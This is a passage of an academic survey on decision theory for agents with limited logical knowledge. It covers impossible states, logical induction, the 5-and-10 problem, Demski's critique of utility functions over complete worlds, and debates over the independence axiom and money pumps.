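Here E is the average over the states in the enlarged set where I is true, u is the utility of outcomes, and h extends each act to the impossible states. The extended act h(f) has the same outcomes as f in the possible states. In the impossible states, it has the outcomes the agent imagines f would yield, so the ticket on "X is 0" pays 1 at (0, 1). Lipman also requires the possible states where I is true to have some probability, unless the agent is indifferent between all acts given I. Without this requirement, one could put all the probability on impossible states, and the theorem would be almost trivial.

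The two conditions on the ordering exclude some common limitations. Someone with time for only one step of reasoning may deduce J from I, and K from J, but not K from I, which violates transitivity. Someone who sees that I implies each of two facts may fail to combine them, which violates the other condition. So the theorem covers people who have not noticed certain connections, but not everyone who runs out of time to follow them.

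The agent's preferences do not determine the impossible states uniquely, but extra assumptions about its logic narrow them down. For example, suppose the agent recognises every case in which one sentence implies another, though it may fail to combine several premises. If its information contains no contradictory sentences, all its states can be built from the possible ones in two steps. The first step keeps only what several possible states have in common, which may leave open whether X is −1 or 1. The second step merges the resulting descriptions, which may produce a state where X is both 0 and 1.

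### Choosing between programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start with an agent's single ranking of simple programs, rather than with states and outcomes. An example of a program is "if t is true, do a; otherwise, do b", where t is a sentence. Two programs can differ even when they would always lead to the same action. For example, "Cardiff if Y is 1, otherwise Amsterdam" and "Cardiff if X is not 0, otherwise Amsterdam" are different programs, but they are the same act in Savage's theory because they yield the same outcome at each of the three possible pairs. The agent in the table gives "Y is 1" a probability of 0.5 and "X is not 0" a probability of 0.8, so it prefers the second program if it likes Cardiff better than Amsterdam.

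This makes it possible to represent people whose choices depend on how the options are worded. In a 1982 experiment, McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. They told one group how many patients out of 100 survive.

| Patients alive | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

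Only 18% of the group given numbers of survivors preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the group given the same figures as numbers of deaths. Blume and colleagues treat "90 live" and "10 die" as separate sentences that some people fail to connect.

An agent's "theory" of the world is the set of sentences it takes for granted. If the theory includes "Y is the square of X", the agent must be indifferent between the two Cardiff programs. The main axiom resembles Scott's condition for comparing events. Suppose two lists of programs have equal length and, in every case the agent's theory allows, lead to the same actions equally often. If, in every pair but one, the agent finds the program on the first list at least as good as its counterpart on the second, it must not strictly prefer the first list's program in the remaining pair. Blume and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of finitely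 many programs satisfies this axiom if and only if it orders them by expected utility for some states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities.

Their basic theorem assumes that the agent understands "and" and "not", but they extend it to agents who do not. The extension considers every way of labelling the relevant sentences true or false, including those that label both a sentence and its negation true.

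However, we can infer little about an agent's exact beliefs from how it ranks a finite list of programs. Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and one sentence, t. An agent ranks a first, then "a if t, otherwise b", then "b if t, otherwise a", and b last. Any probability for t above 1/2 fits this ranking, as does any utility function on which a is better than b.

### Elliott's incoherent believers

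Lipman, like Blume and colleagues, finds states relative to which the agent is coherent. Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017), instead lets the agent's beliefs be incoherent. He notes that even the more permissive alternatives to expected utility usually require an agent to be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that implies it. Ordinary people often miss implications, so he wanted a theorem without this requirement.

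Elliott adapts Ramsey's method of measuring utilities and beliefs with simple two-prize gambles, and works out the agent's confidence in each proposition separately. The agent in the table values a gamble with prizes of utility 0 and 1 at 0.7 when the better prize depends on X being 1, and at 0.5 when it depends on Y being 1. Elliott's method takes these values as the agent's degrees of belief, even though Y must be 1 whenever X is, without using an impossible state to explain them.

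The agent must still be consistent about each proposition. Whatever the two prizes are, the utility of a gamble on "X is 1" must be 70% of the way from the utility of the worse prize to that of the better one. The prizes must also reflect whether the proposition that decides the gamble is true, so the better prize might be "a trip to Cardiff, with X equal to 1". The agent only needs to believe that this outcome implies that X is 1, so Elliott does not have to assume that the agent recognises implications in general.

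The theorem is flexible because its axioms constrain only preferences over the chosen outcomes and simple gambles. The agent's other preferences can be irregular in any way, so, as Elliott acknowledges, the theorem has limited power to predict or explain them. It also takes as given which propositions the agent has opinions about and assumes that the agent never mistakes something possible for something impossible. Like Ramsey, Elliott assumes that the agent's confidence in a claim and its confidence in the claim's negation add up to 1.

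### What preferences can still rule out

If theorists may add whatever impossible states they need, maximising expected utility becomes a much weaker requirement. Lipman found that enlarging the set of states can even explain away violations of the sure-thing principle by an agent that recognises every logical equivalence. Blume and colleagues cite a similar 2016 result by Grabiszewski that, in a finite problem, any complete and transitive ranking of acts that meets a monotonicity condition fits expected utility for some choice of states. They conclude that the theory's empirical content comes from what the states and outcomes mean.

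Similarly, an agent can hold all four opinions about the five runners without conflict if it has not noticed how the eight events overlap and treats them as unrelated sentences.

Neither Lipman's theorem nor the one about programs allows a circular ranking of options given the same information. An agent also cannot consistently hold the four opinions once it accepts that exactly one of the five runners will win and recognises how the events overlap. Preferences can therefore still conflict with probabilities, but showing a conflict requires evidence about what the agent has worked out.

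Blume and colleagues suggest one source of such evidence. An agent that takes a sentence for granted does not care what a program would do if the sentence were false. But this indifference, like indifference about Savage's null events, can have other causes. A more direct test is to explain the relation to the agent. If it then raises its price for Y from 0.5 to 0.8, its earlier mistake probably came from ignorance. If it accepts that Y is the square of X but would still buy X at 0.6 and sell Y at 0.5, ignorance of the relation no longer excuses those prices.

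These theories also leave open how confident someone should be about a digit of pi before calculating it. Logical induction, a later method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, addresses that question.

### Impossible worlds and limited awareness

Other models of limited reasoners keep every state logically possible but restrict which sentences the agent is aware of. The agent believes a sentence only if it is aware of the sentence and the sentence is true in every state the agent considers possible. The agent can then know that X is 1 without believing that Y is 1, because it has never thought about Y.

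Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella compared this approach with impossible worlds in *Dealing with logical omniscience* (2011). They found that the two can describe the same agents in some settings, but not always when the agents assign probabilities. In a model where every state is possible, "X is 1" can never be more probable than "Y is 1". Limiting an agent's awareness can remove the agent's opinion about Y, but it cannot produce the mistaken probabilities in the table.

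Awareness is a better model for people who lack a concept. Blume and colleagues imagine two people trading shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. One judges the shares by their price-to-earnings ratio, and the other by astrology. Neither understands the other's terms, but they can still trade, and a model need not give either of them probabilities for sentences they do not understand. The expert on P versus NP, by contrast, understands the question and is 95% confident of an answer. If mathematics settles the question, the answer is the same in every logically possible state, so some of her probability must fall on impossible states.

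## Computable beliefs about mathematics and one's own choice, 2009–2026

A bettor who has not calculated a distant digit of pi still needs a probability for it. Hacking and Garber explained why the bettor may be uncertain, but not how uncertain to be. No computer program can assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic so that the probabilities are coherent and every theorem gets probability 1.

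### Why perfect coherence is out of reach

Suppose P is such a program, and let "theorem" mean anything that follows from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, and each time accept either the sentence or its negation. If A is the conjunction of everything accepted so far and S is the next sentence, coherence requires that

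P(A) = P(A and S) + P(A and not S).

If P(A) is positive, at least one term on the right is positive. We accept S if the first term is at least as large as the second, and "not S" otherwise. The accepted sentences then always have a positive probability of being true together.

This procedure accepts every theorem and never accepts a contradiction, because contradictions and the negations of theorems have probability 0. It would therefore answer every question of arithmetic consistently and in agreement with the axioms. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this, so P cannot exist.

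Any workable method must achieve less. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits the logician Haim Gaifman with first defining precisely, in 1964, what coherence means for the probabilities of logical sentences. A theorem must have probability 1, and a sentence that contradicts the axioms must have probability 0. If the axioms imply that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" must be the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman showed that such probabilities are equivalent to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of labelling every sentence true or false. He also proposed that an agent's confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as the instances the agent has checked approach all instances.

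In 2012 Abram Demski gave an algorithm whose probabilities become coherent in the limit as it keeps running. Demski also stated formally that any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if there are infinitely many, should have positive probability. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and co-authors called for Gaifman's condition on general claims and a ban on extreme probabilities for anything unproved. They defined an attractive distribution over sentences, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can approximate it. Even a program that can revise its answers forever cannot approach probabilities that meet both demands and a weak form of coherence.

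A simple program can eventually get every theorem right by giving each sentence probability 0 and switching to 1 when it finds a proof. But its probabilities are useless before it finds the proof, when a bettor needs them.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues' method, logical induction, sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. A share bought at that price is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price also serves as the day's probability for the sentence. As with de Finetti's bookmaker, anyone may buy or sell at that price.

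Meanwhile, a separate program produces a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every sentence with a proof of at most n characters. The cases still open on that day are the ways of marking sentences true or false that respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and mark everything on the list true. They resemble Hacking's personally possible cases, and the list rules out more of them as it grows.

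The opponents are traders, which are programs that compute each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. A trader's running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and the size of its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

Continuity is required because some sentences are about the prices themselves. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and its shares are worth 1 dollar; otherwise it is false and they are worth nothing. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would therefore profit at every price. But a trader whose orders vary continuously, and who buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6, must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

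A trader's total in each open case is its cash plus what its shares would be worth in that case. The trader exploits the prices if its totals over all days and open cases never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with limited computing time can exploit them.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 100, the trader has risked at most 50 dollars and gains 50 cents more each day after that. A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear on the list. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars in every open case, even if the axioms settle neither A nor B.

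Prices fail de Finetti's test if they allow even one sure loss, including one that only a much better mathematician could foresee. The logical induction criterion permits any finite loss and covers only opponents with limited time to calculate, so it is weak enough for a program to satisfy.

On day n, the program takes the first n traders from a list of all the eligible ones, caps each one's losses with a budget, and combines their orders into those of one merged trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing in any open case. Such prices exist because the orders change continuously with the prices. The permitted gains shrink so fast from day to day that their sum is finite, so the merged trader doesn't exploit the prices. No single trader exploits them either, because the budgets and weights limit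 the combined losses of all the others to 2 dollars, so if one trader exploited the prices, the merged trader would too.

### What the prices come to respect

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept moving between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high.

The limiting prices also meet Gaifman's three conditions. If a theorem's price approached 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then make about 10 cents a day. The limiting prices are therefore coherent probabilities that assign 1 to every theorem. This does not contradict the earlier impossibility proof, because a program can compute each day's prices but not their limits.

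A sentence that the axioms never refute keeps a positive probability in the limit. Suppose its price fell towards 0. A trader could spend 50 cents on one share when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total, but it would keep acquiring shares. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, it always remains possible that each share is worth a dollar, so the trader's possible gains have no limit. By the same argument, a sentence that the axioms never prove has a limiting probability below 1.

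This is a version of full support, where the stated set contains every sentence consistent with the axioms. It conflicts with Gaifman's condition on general claims. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms prove this only for each input separately. The probability of each separate claim approaches 1, but the probability of the general claim stays below 1 even in the limit.

These results about limits would be of little use to a bettor with a deadline, but some patterns appear in the prices much earlier. If a sequence of theorems is quick to write down, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Some sequences of digits of pi lie at positions that grow too fast for anyone to calculate the digits in time. If no efficient method predicts the digits in such a sequence better than chance, the price on day n of "the nth of these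 digits is 7" approaches 0.1. This supports the bettor who priced each of the ten digits at 0.1, although those prices fail de Finetti's test.

### Expectations for a number and its square

Garrabrant and colleagues extend the method from sentences to quantities. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably describes exactly one number, even if nobody has worked out which. For a quantity Q between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is

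Eₙ(Q) = [Pₙ(Q > 0) + Pₙ(Q > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(Q > (n − 1)/n)] / n,

where Pₙ stands for that day's prices. If the four prices on day 4 are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the expectation is 2.2/4 = 0.55. This formula always gives a number between 0 and 1, even on days when the prices are incoherent.

These expectations satisfy linear relations in the limit. Suppose that for each n the axioms prove Zₙ = aXₙ + bYₙ, and that all these formulas are quick to write down. Then the difference between Eₙ(Zₙ) and aEₙ(Xₙ) + bEₙ(Yₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows. The same holds for linear inequalities.

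To apply this to a number and its square, take the same sequence of remote digits of pi. Let Xₙ be 1 if the nth digit is 7, 8 or 9, −1 if it is 0, 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise, and let Yₙ be the square of Xₙ. (One can rescale Xₙ to lie between 0 and 1.) Although squaring is not linear, both quantities are linear combinations of the same two events. Xₙ is the event "Xₙ is 1" minus the event "Xₙ is −1", and Yₙ is their sum. So the expectations come to satisfy the limits derived earlier for coherent prices, |E[X]| ≤ E[Y] ≤ 1. If the digits are unpredictable, the expectations approach 0 for Xₙ and 0.6 for Yₙ.

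Suppose instead that the expectations kept returning to 0.6 for Xₙ and 0.5 for Yₙ. A trader could sell Xₙ and buy Yₙ, taking in a net 0.1. Until the theorem list settles the digit, it may not rule out the case where Xₙ is 1 and Yₙ is 0, which would leave the trader down 0.9. The trader therefore waits for the list to settle each pair before trading again. Each completed trade gains at least 0.1, and the trader never has more than 0.9 at risk, so it would exploit the prices.

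The axioms may also leave the value of X undecided. Suppose they allow all four combinations of truth values for A and B. Let X be 1 if A is true, −1 if A is false and B is true, and 0 if both are false. Then all three possible pairs of X and its square have positive probability in the limit, while the probability of each impossible pair goes to 0. The limiting prices are therefore strictly coherent.

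### No promises for today

None of this constrains the prices on any particular day. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23 and changed nothing else, the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because one day's mistakes can lose only a finite amount. Early prices can also be inconsistent without such interference. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "A and B" costs 0.12 on day 17 and B costs 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second would make the probability of A given B 1,200%, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1.

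No program can calculate in general how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1, either. Suppose one could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if it were a theorem. One could then search for a proof of a sentence while checking every margin for a later day when the price falls outside it. If the sentence is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so such a day must turn up for some margin. This would be a mechanical test for theorems, which is known to be impossible.

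An agent using logical induction may therefore price X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5 today, and an opponent who knows how they are related can take its money. The criterion guarantees only that the agent will not make such mistakes forever. Logical induction also does not answer Savage's question about the effort of thinking, since the algorithm cannot focus its computation on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use.

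### Five dollars or ten

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction when one program has to predict what another will do but cannot yet prove what that will be. A program that makes choices has the same problem with its own behaviour. Its action follows logically from its code and inputs, so the action is a mathematical fact that the program may be uncertain about until it has finished deciding.

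Suppose an agent of this kind may take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. It calculates its expected payoff given each action and takes the note with the higher one. For the larger note,

E[payoff | takes 10] = 10 × P(takes 10 and receives 10) / P(takes 10).

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, this is zero divided by zero. "I take the 10" then has no desirability in Jeffrey's theory either.

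The agent's choice then depends on how the programmer fills the gap. If the program treats an undefined expectation as 0, the agent takes the 5, and its certainty is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues instead set every conditional probability to 1 when the condition has a price of 0. An agent following this convention would expect the highest possible payoff from any action it had ruled out. It would take the 10, but it would also take an empty envelope if it had been certain it would leave it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in a shorter account of the method, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), that conditioning "dogmatic" beliefs can cause problems, of which this is an example.

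Giving an action a small positive probability makes the expected payoff given that action well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose the agent gives "takes 10 and receives 10" probability 0.0001 and "takes 10 and receives nothing" probability 0.0009. Its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is then 10 × 0.0001/0.001 = 1, which is less than 5, so it takes the 5. The agent's only mistake is giving probability 0.0009 to an impossible outcome, and taking the 5 keeps it from discovering the mistake. A trader who knows that the 10-dollar note really pays 10 dollars cannot make much from this, because shares in "takes 10 and receives 10" are worthless if the agent takes the 5.

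If the agent faces this choice every day and always takes the 5, logical induction drives both of these probabilities towards 0 but does not determine their ratio, which the choice depends on.

This failure differs from the earlier conflicts between preferences and probabilities. The agent that is certain it will take the 5 dollars gets 5 when it could have had 10, even if its probabilities for everything that happens are coherent, it acts on its expected payoffs as far as they are defined, and it predicts its own behaviour correctly.

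The problem also arises for agents that use proofs instead of probabilities. Suppose a program searches for a proof that "if I take the 5, I receive 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I receive nothing". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 otherwise. This looks prudent because the program gives up the 10 only if it can prove that taking it would yield nothing.

But in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose S has a proof. The program then finds it and takes the 5. The first half of S is true because the program receives 5 dollars, and the second half is true because it does not take the 10. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional. Löb's theorem states that whenever the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S", they also prove S. The program therefore finds its proof and takes the 5. Levine uses the theorem to show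 that certain programs cooperate with copies of themselves, and also describes a bounded version for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

The problem is the meaning of "if". To choose, an agent needs to know what it would receive if it took the 10. When it will not take the 10, it cannot learn this from the logical "if" or from a conditional probability. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted their method to give reasonable answers about what would follow if a false statement were true, but they say it is unclear whether it does.

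### Making the agent experiment

One remedy is to force the agent to try both actions. Suppose a random device makes the choice on 2% of occasions, picking each note half the time. The probability of "takes 10" is then at least 0.01, whatever the agent would otherwise do, so the expected payoff is always well defined.

It also becomes accurate over many repetitions. Suppose the probabilities of "takes 10" and "takes 10 and receives 10" come within 0.0001 of each other. Since the first is at least 0.01, the second divided by the first is at least 0.99, and the expected payoff is at least 9.90 dollars. Without experiments, the same small error could reduce the expected payoff to 0. With them, the agent takes the 10 unless the device picks the 5, and averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 dollars, so experimenting costs it 5 cents on average.

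This works only if the agent cannot predict the device. If it could tell that the device would not interfere on a given day, it could again become certain that it would take the 5. Experiments also help little with a choice that the agent faces only once, because the one trial comes too late to inform the decision. They can be dangerous too. If one option is fatal and the device picks it 1% of the time, the agent has a 63% chance of dying within 100 choices.

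An agent can learn to make the worse choice even from harmless experiments. Suppose a guard takes the 10-dollar note back whenever the device picked it, but would let the agent keep it if the agent chose it deliberately. The agent then gets nothing whenever it experiments with the 10, so it learns to take the 5. Its expectation given "takes 10" is correct, because it only ever takes the 10 as an experiment. But the average result of those experiments differs from what it would get by choosing the 10 deliberately.

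### Values without complete worlds

An agent that has trouble evaluating its own actions may have even more trouble evaluating whole worlds. In 2020 Demski criticised a common picture in which a world is a complete physical description of everything that ever happens, and a computable utility function assigns a number to each world. Computable means that, for any margin of error, some program can read part of a world's description, stop, and print a number within that margin of the world's utility.

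In Demski's counterexample, an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. The history of the world can be written as a row of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day of the press and zeros elsewhere. If a program reading only zeros stops after, say, 1,000 digits and prints a number close to −10, it must print the same number for a history with 1,000 zeros followed by a 1, which is worth 10. So no program can compute this utility function, although the preference is simple.

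Demski recommends Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which assigns values directly to propositions and does not require complete worlds. For example, suppose the agent gives probability 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. Its situation initially has value 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10) = 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/3, and the value is about −3.3. After three days without a press, the probability is 1/9 and the value is about −7.8. The agent can calculate these values without reading an infinite history. It can also see that pressing the button is worth 10, so it presses it at once.

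Demski's second argument does not depend on computability. People value things such as tables, friends and beauty, and they can learn about atoms without redefining those values in terms of atoms. Any situation they can imagine could be described in more detail, so their thinking may contain no complete worlds for a utility function to apply to.

### An uncomputable expectation

A reviewer of Demski's argument replied that the button example used conveniently chosen probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program by tossing a fair coin for each bit of its code, and that the button gets pressed on day n if the program halts at step n. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite history, because a program can read at most n bits of its code in n steps, leaving at most 2ⁿ cases to check. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is the probability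 that a random program halts, which is known as Chaitin's constant and is uncomputable.

Suppose someone knew the constant, Ω, to any accuracy they liked. They could run all programs side by side until the total from those that had halted was less than 1/2ⁿ below Ω. Any n-bit program still running would add 1/2ⁿ by halting, taking the total above Ω, so it must run forever. They could therefore work out which programs halt, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Ω is therefore uncomputable, and so is the agent's expected utility, which is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10. Moving from worlds to propositions does not help this agent, even though its probabilities for finite histories are all computable.

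Demski's preferred version of the theory uses logical induction instead of exact calculation. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that does not make them too easy to exploit. Since Ω is a logically defined quantity, the agent would have an expectation for it every day, and these expectations would converge.

However, the agent's expectations would converge to a number that is too high. Some programs run forever although the axioms cannot prove that they do. For such a program, the sentence "this program halts" is false but never refuted, so it keeps a positive probability in the limit. The agent's limiting expectation therefore counts every program that halts and also gives some weight to programs that never will. No trader can exploit this error, because no proof ever reveals it. Logical induction thus gives the agent an estimate it can act on, but the estimate differs from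 the expected utility that the theory calls for.

The reviewer had expected an appeal to logical induction and thought that Demski had not yet shown that it would work. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and preferred to understand the simplest cases before generalising.

Another critic suggested a simpler way to keep the utility function. If the agent cares only about whether the button ever gets pressed, it needs only two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed", and a function that assigns 10 to one and −10 to the other is trivial to compute. Demski answered that two outcomes are too few to represent what the agent observes, which is only whether the button has been pressed so far. The proposal moves the difficulty from the utilities to the probabilities, where the example of the random program shows that it can be just as severe.

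A further objection is that there may be no best plan. If pressing the button a day later is always slightly better, but never pressing it is worst, then any plan to press it on a given day is worse than pressing it the next day. Demski accepts this and suggests that the agent try to limit its losses instead of looking for a perfect plan, much as logical induction limits what traders can win. Demski wants the theory to allow every preference that is safe from exploitation, so that it does not rule out preferences people actually have.

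### Dai's placeholder

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a plan that specifies an action for everything it might observe. It judges the plan from the standpoint it had before observing anything. If the agent is a program, the consequences of its plan are partly a mathematical question, and the agent may not know the answer. Dai had the agent maximise expected utility over the possible answers, but called this a placeholder until someone worked out the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

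Logical induction has since supplied probabilities for such questions, but it does not show that an agent should choose by averaging utilities weighted by those probabilities. In a 2026 discussion of the independence axiom, Dai recalled the placeholder and wrote that, to Dai's knowledge, the problem was still open.

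## Whether rationality requires expected utility, 1988–2026

Dai's placeholder rests on an assumption that economists and philosophers have disputed for decades. To calculate expected utility, an agent values each possibility separately and adds up the results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom permits this, because it requires an agent who prefers A to B to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of C. Representation theorems show what follows from this axiom, but not that a rational agent must obey it. Since 1988, the main arguments that rationality requires obeying it have concerned decisions made in stages.

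### Hammond's decision trees

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from assumptions about decision trees. A decision tree is a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and that has an outcome at the end of each branch. Hammond considered a rule that picks out the acceptable options at every choice. According to a summary that Hammond endorsed, Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), he made three main assumptions about this rule:

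- If two trees put the same outcomes within reach, acceptable choices lead to the same outcomes in both.
- The agent treats the part of the tree that still lies ahead as it would treat a new problem, however it got there.
- The rule covers every logically possible finite tree.

Two decision trees are enough to derive independence. In the first, the agent gets C with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses between A and B. In the second, the agent chooses at the start between a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so the agent must end up with the same one in both. In the first tree, C is no longer possible when the agent chooses, so it must choose as if only A and B had ever been on offer. In the second tree, it therefore picks the lottery with A exactly when it would pick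 A over B.

Hammond's assumptions also make the agent's preferences complete and transitive. If the acceptable choices vary continuously with the odds, the agent maximises expected utility. Deriving probabilities for events without known odds requires further assumptions. One is that the same outcomes are available in every state, but a good omelette, for example, is not available if the egg is rotten. Hammond returned to the theory in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), again with an unrestricted domain of finite trees.

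Hammond's argument assumes that the agent can tell when two trees offer the same outcomes. An agent that has not noticed that Y is the square of X may make one choice in a tree that pays out when Y is 1 and a different choice in a tree that pays out when X is not 0. Under Hammond's assumptions, the agent then counts as irrational whether the difference comes from its ignorance or its preferences. The argument still works for trees that the agent recognises as equivalent, including all those with stated odds.

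### Paying to avoid one's own choice

A money pump shows how someone who violates independence can lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes someone who prefers 1 million dollars for certain to a 1/2 chance of 3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a 1/3 chance of 3 million to a 2/3 chance of 1 million, because they may get nothing either way. No utilities fit both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0 and getting 3 million has utility 1, the utility of getting 1 million would have to be above 1/2 for the first preference and below 1/2 for the second.

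Suppose this person holds a ticket that depends on an event with probability 2/3. If the event happens, the ticket gives a 1/2 chance of 3 million dollars, and a dealer will offer 1 million in cash for it. If the event does not happen, the ticket is worthless. Before anyone knows whether the event will happen, the person can pay the dealer 1,000 dollars to cancel the later offer. The person knows all this in advance and has three plans to choose from.

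| Plan | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | 1/2 chance of 3 million, minus 1,000 | Minus 1,000 |
| Refuse the fee, then take the cash | 1 million | Nothing |
| Refuse the fee, then keep the ticket | 1/2 chance of 3 million | Nothing |

The person prefers 1 million to a 1/2 chance of 3 million, so they can predict that they would take the cash. If they don't pay the fee, they therefore have a 2/3 chance of 1 million. They prefer a 1/3 chance of 3 million, and if that preference is strong enough to outweigh the 1,000-dollar fee, they pay. But they could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both offers. Whatever happens, they end up with 1,000 dollars less than if they had done that.

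Gustafsson requires the victim of a money pump to know the whole set-up in advance, so a dealer who profits from knowing that Y is the square of X proves nothing about the customer's preferences. But the ticket above involves only stated odds, so this pump works equally well on someone who has not noticed the square, and failing to notice it does not excuse their preferences.

The pump works only against people whose preference reverses when C enters the lottery, while the axiom also rules out a preference that turns into indifference. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, shows that this difference matters by constructing a theory in which outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling". The value of a lottery is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or 0 if that is negative. A good outcome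 for certain is therefore worth 1 and a neutral one 0, but if each is mixed equally with a cancelling outcome, both lotteries are worth 0 and the preference becomes indifference. This theory meets the other three axioms and never reverses a preference, but it is not expected utility. To exclude it, Gustafsson needs further assumptions, including that rational preferences are complete and transitive.

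The case for continuity is weaker still. Someone who would pay a fixed sum for any chance of a better prize, however tiny, is almost certain to get nothing for the money. But they might win, so *Money-Pump Arguments* counts this as almost, but not quite, a money pump.

### Sticking to the plan

Theorists call the person who pays the fee a sophisticated chooser, meaning someone who predicts their own later choices and plans around them. In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen defended an alternative called resolute choice, in which a person picks the best plan for the whole tree and then carries it out. With the dealer, a resolute chooser refuses the fee and later refuses the cash. Hammond's argument requires people both to follow through on their plans and to judge each choice only by what can still happen. A resolute chooser does only the first, so they can violate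 independence without losing money.

The difficulty comes when the event has happened and the dealer offers 1 million dollars. The person prefers the million to the ticket, and the case where the ticket is worthless no longer matters. Refusing seems to mean acting against their preference. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers other ways to describe the refusal and finds none of them convincing. If adopting the plan changed the person's preferences, they escaped only by abandoning the preferences they meant to defend. If it made them unable to accept the cash, they had the option of binding themselves at the start, which the original problem did not include. If they now care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, they care about a past decision after the reasons for it have lapsed.

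In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz concedes that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He argues that rationality governs actions one at a time, whereas McClennen's defenders judge actions as parts of a plan. The money pump cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about who ends up with more money.

Resoluteness has another drawback for agents that are still working out how quantities are related. Suppose an agent plans to buy X at 0.6 and sell Y at 0.5, and then notices that Y is the square of X. If it sticks to its plan, it accepts a loss it now knows is certain. It could have planned for this discovery if it had suspected a relation, but no agent can plan for every discovery it has not thought of.

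### An exchange in 2026

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before finding that geometry could do without it. The author originally wrote that both resolute and sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that sophisticated choosers are not. On the usual definition, a money pump makes someone pay for what they could have kept for free, and a sophisticated chooser who violates independence sometimes does that, as the 1,000-dollar fee shows. Their plan can be worse, whatever happens, than another plan that was open to them. The author accepted the correction and added a note that only resolute choosers are immune.

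Thornley also objected that resolute choosers act against their present preferences. The author replied that their preferences may concern the whole course of events and never change. The essay's example comes from ergodicity economics, an approach associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the growth rate of its wealth over time. Suppose a coin toss raises a gambler's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average gain is 5%, but one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Someone who keeps betting everything will almost surely go broke, so an agent that maximises growth refuses the bet.

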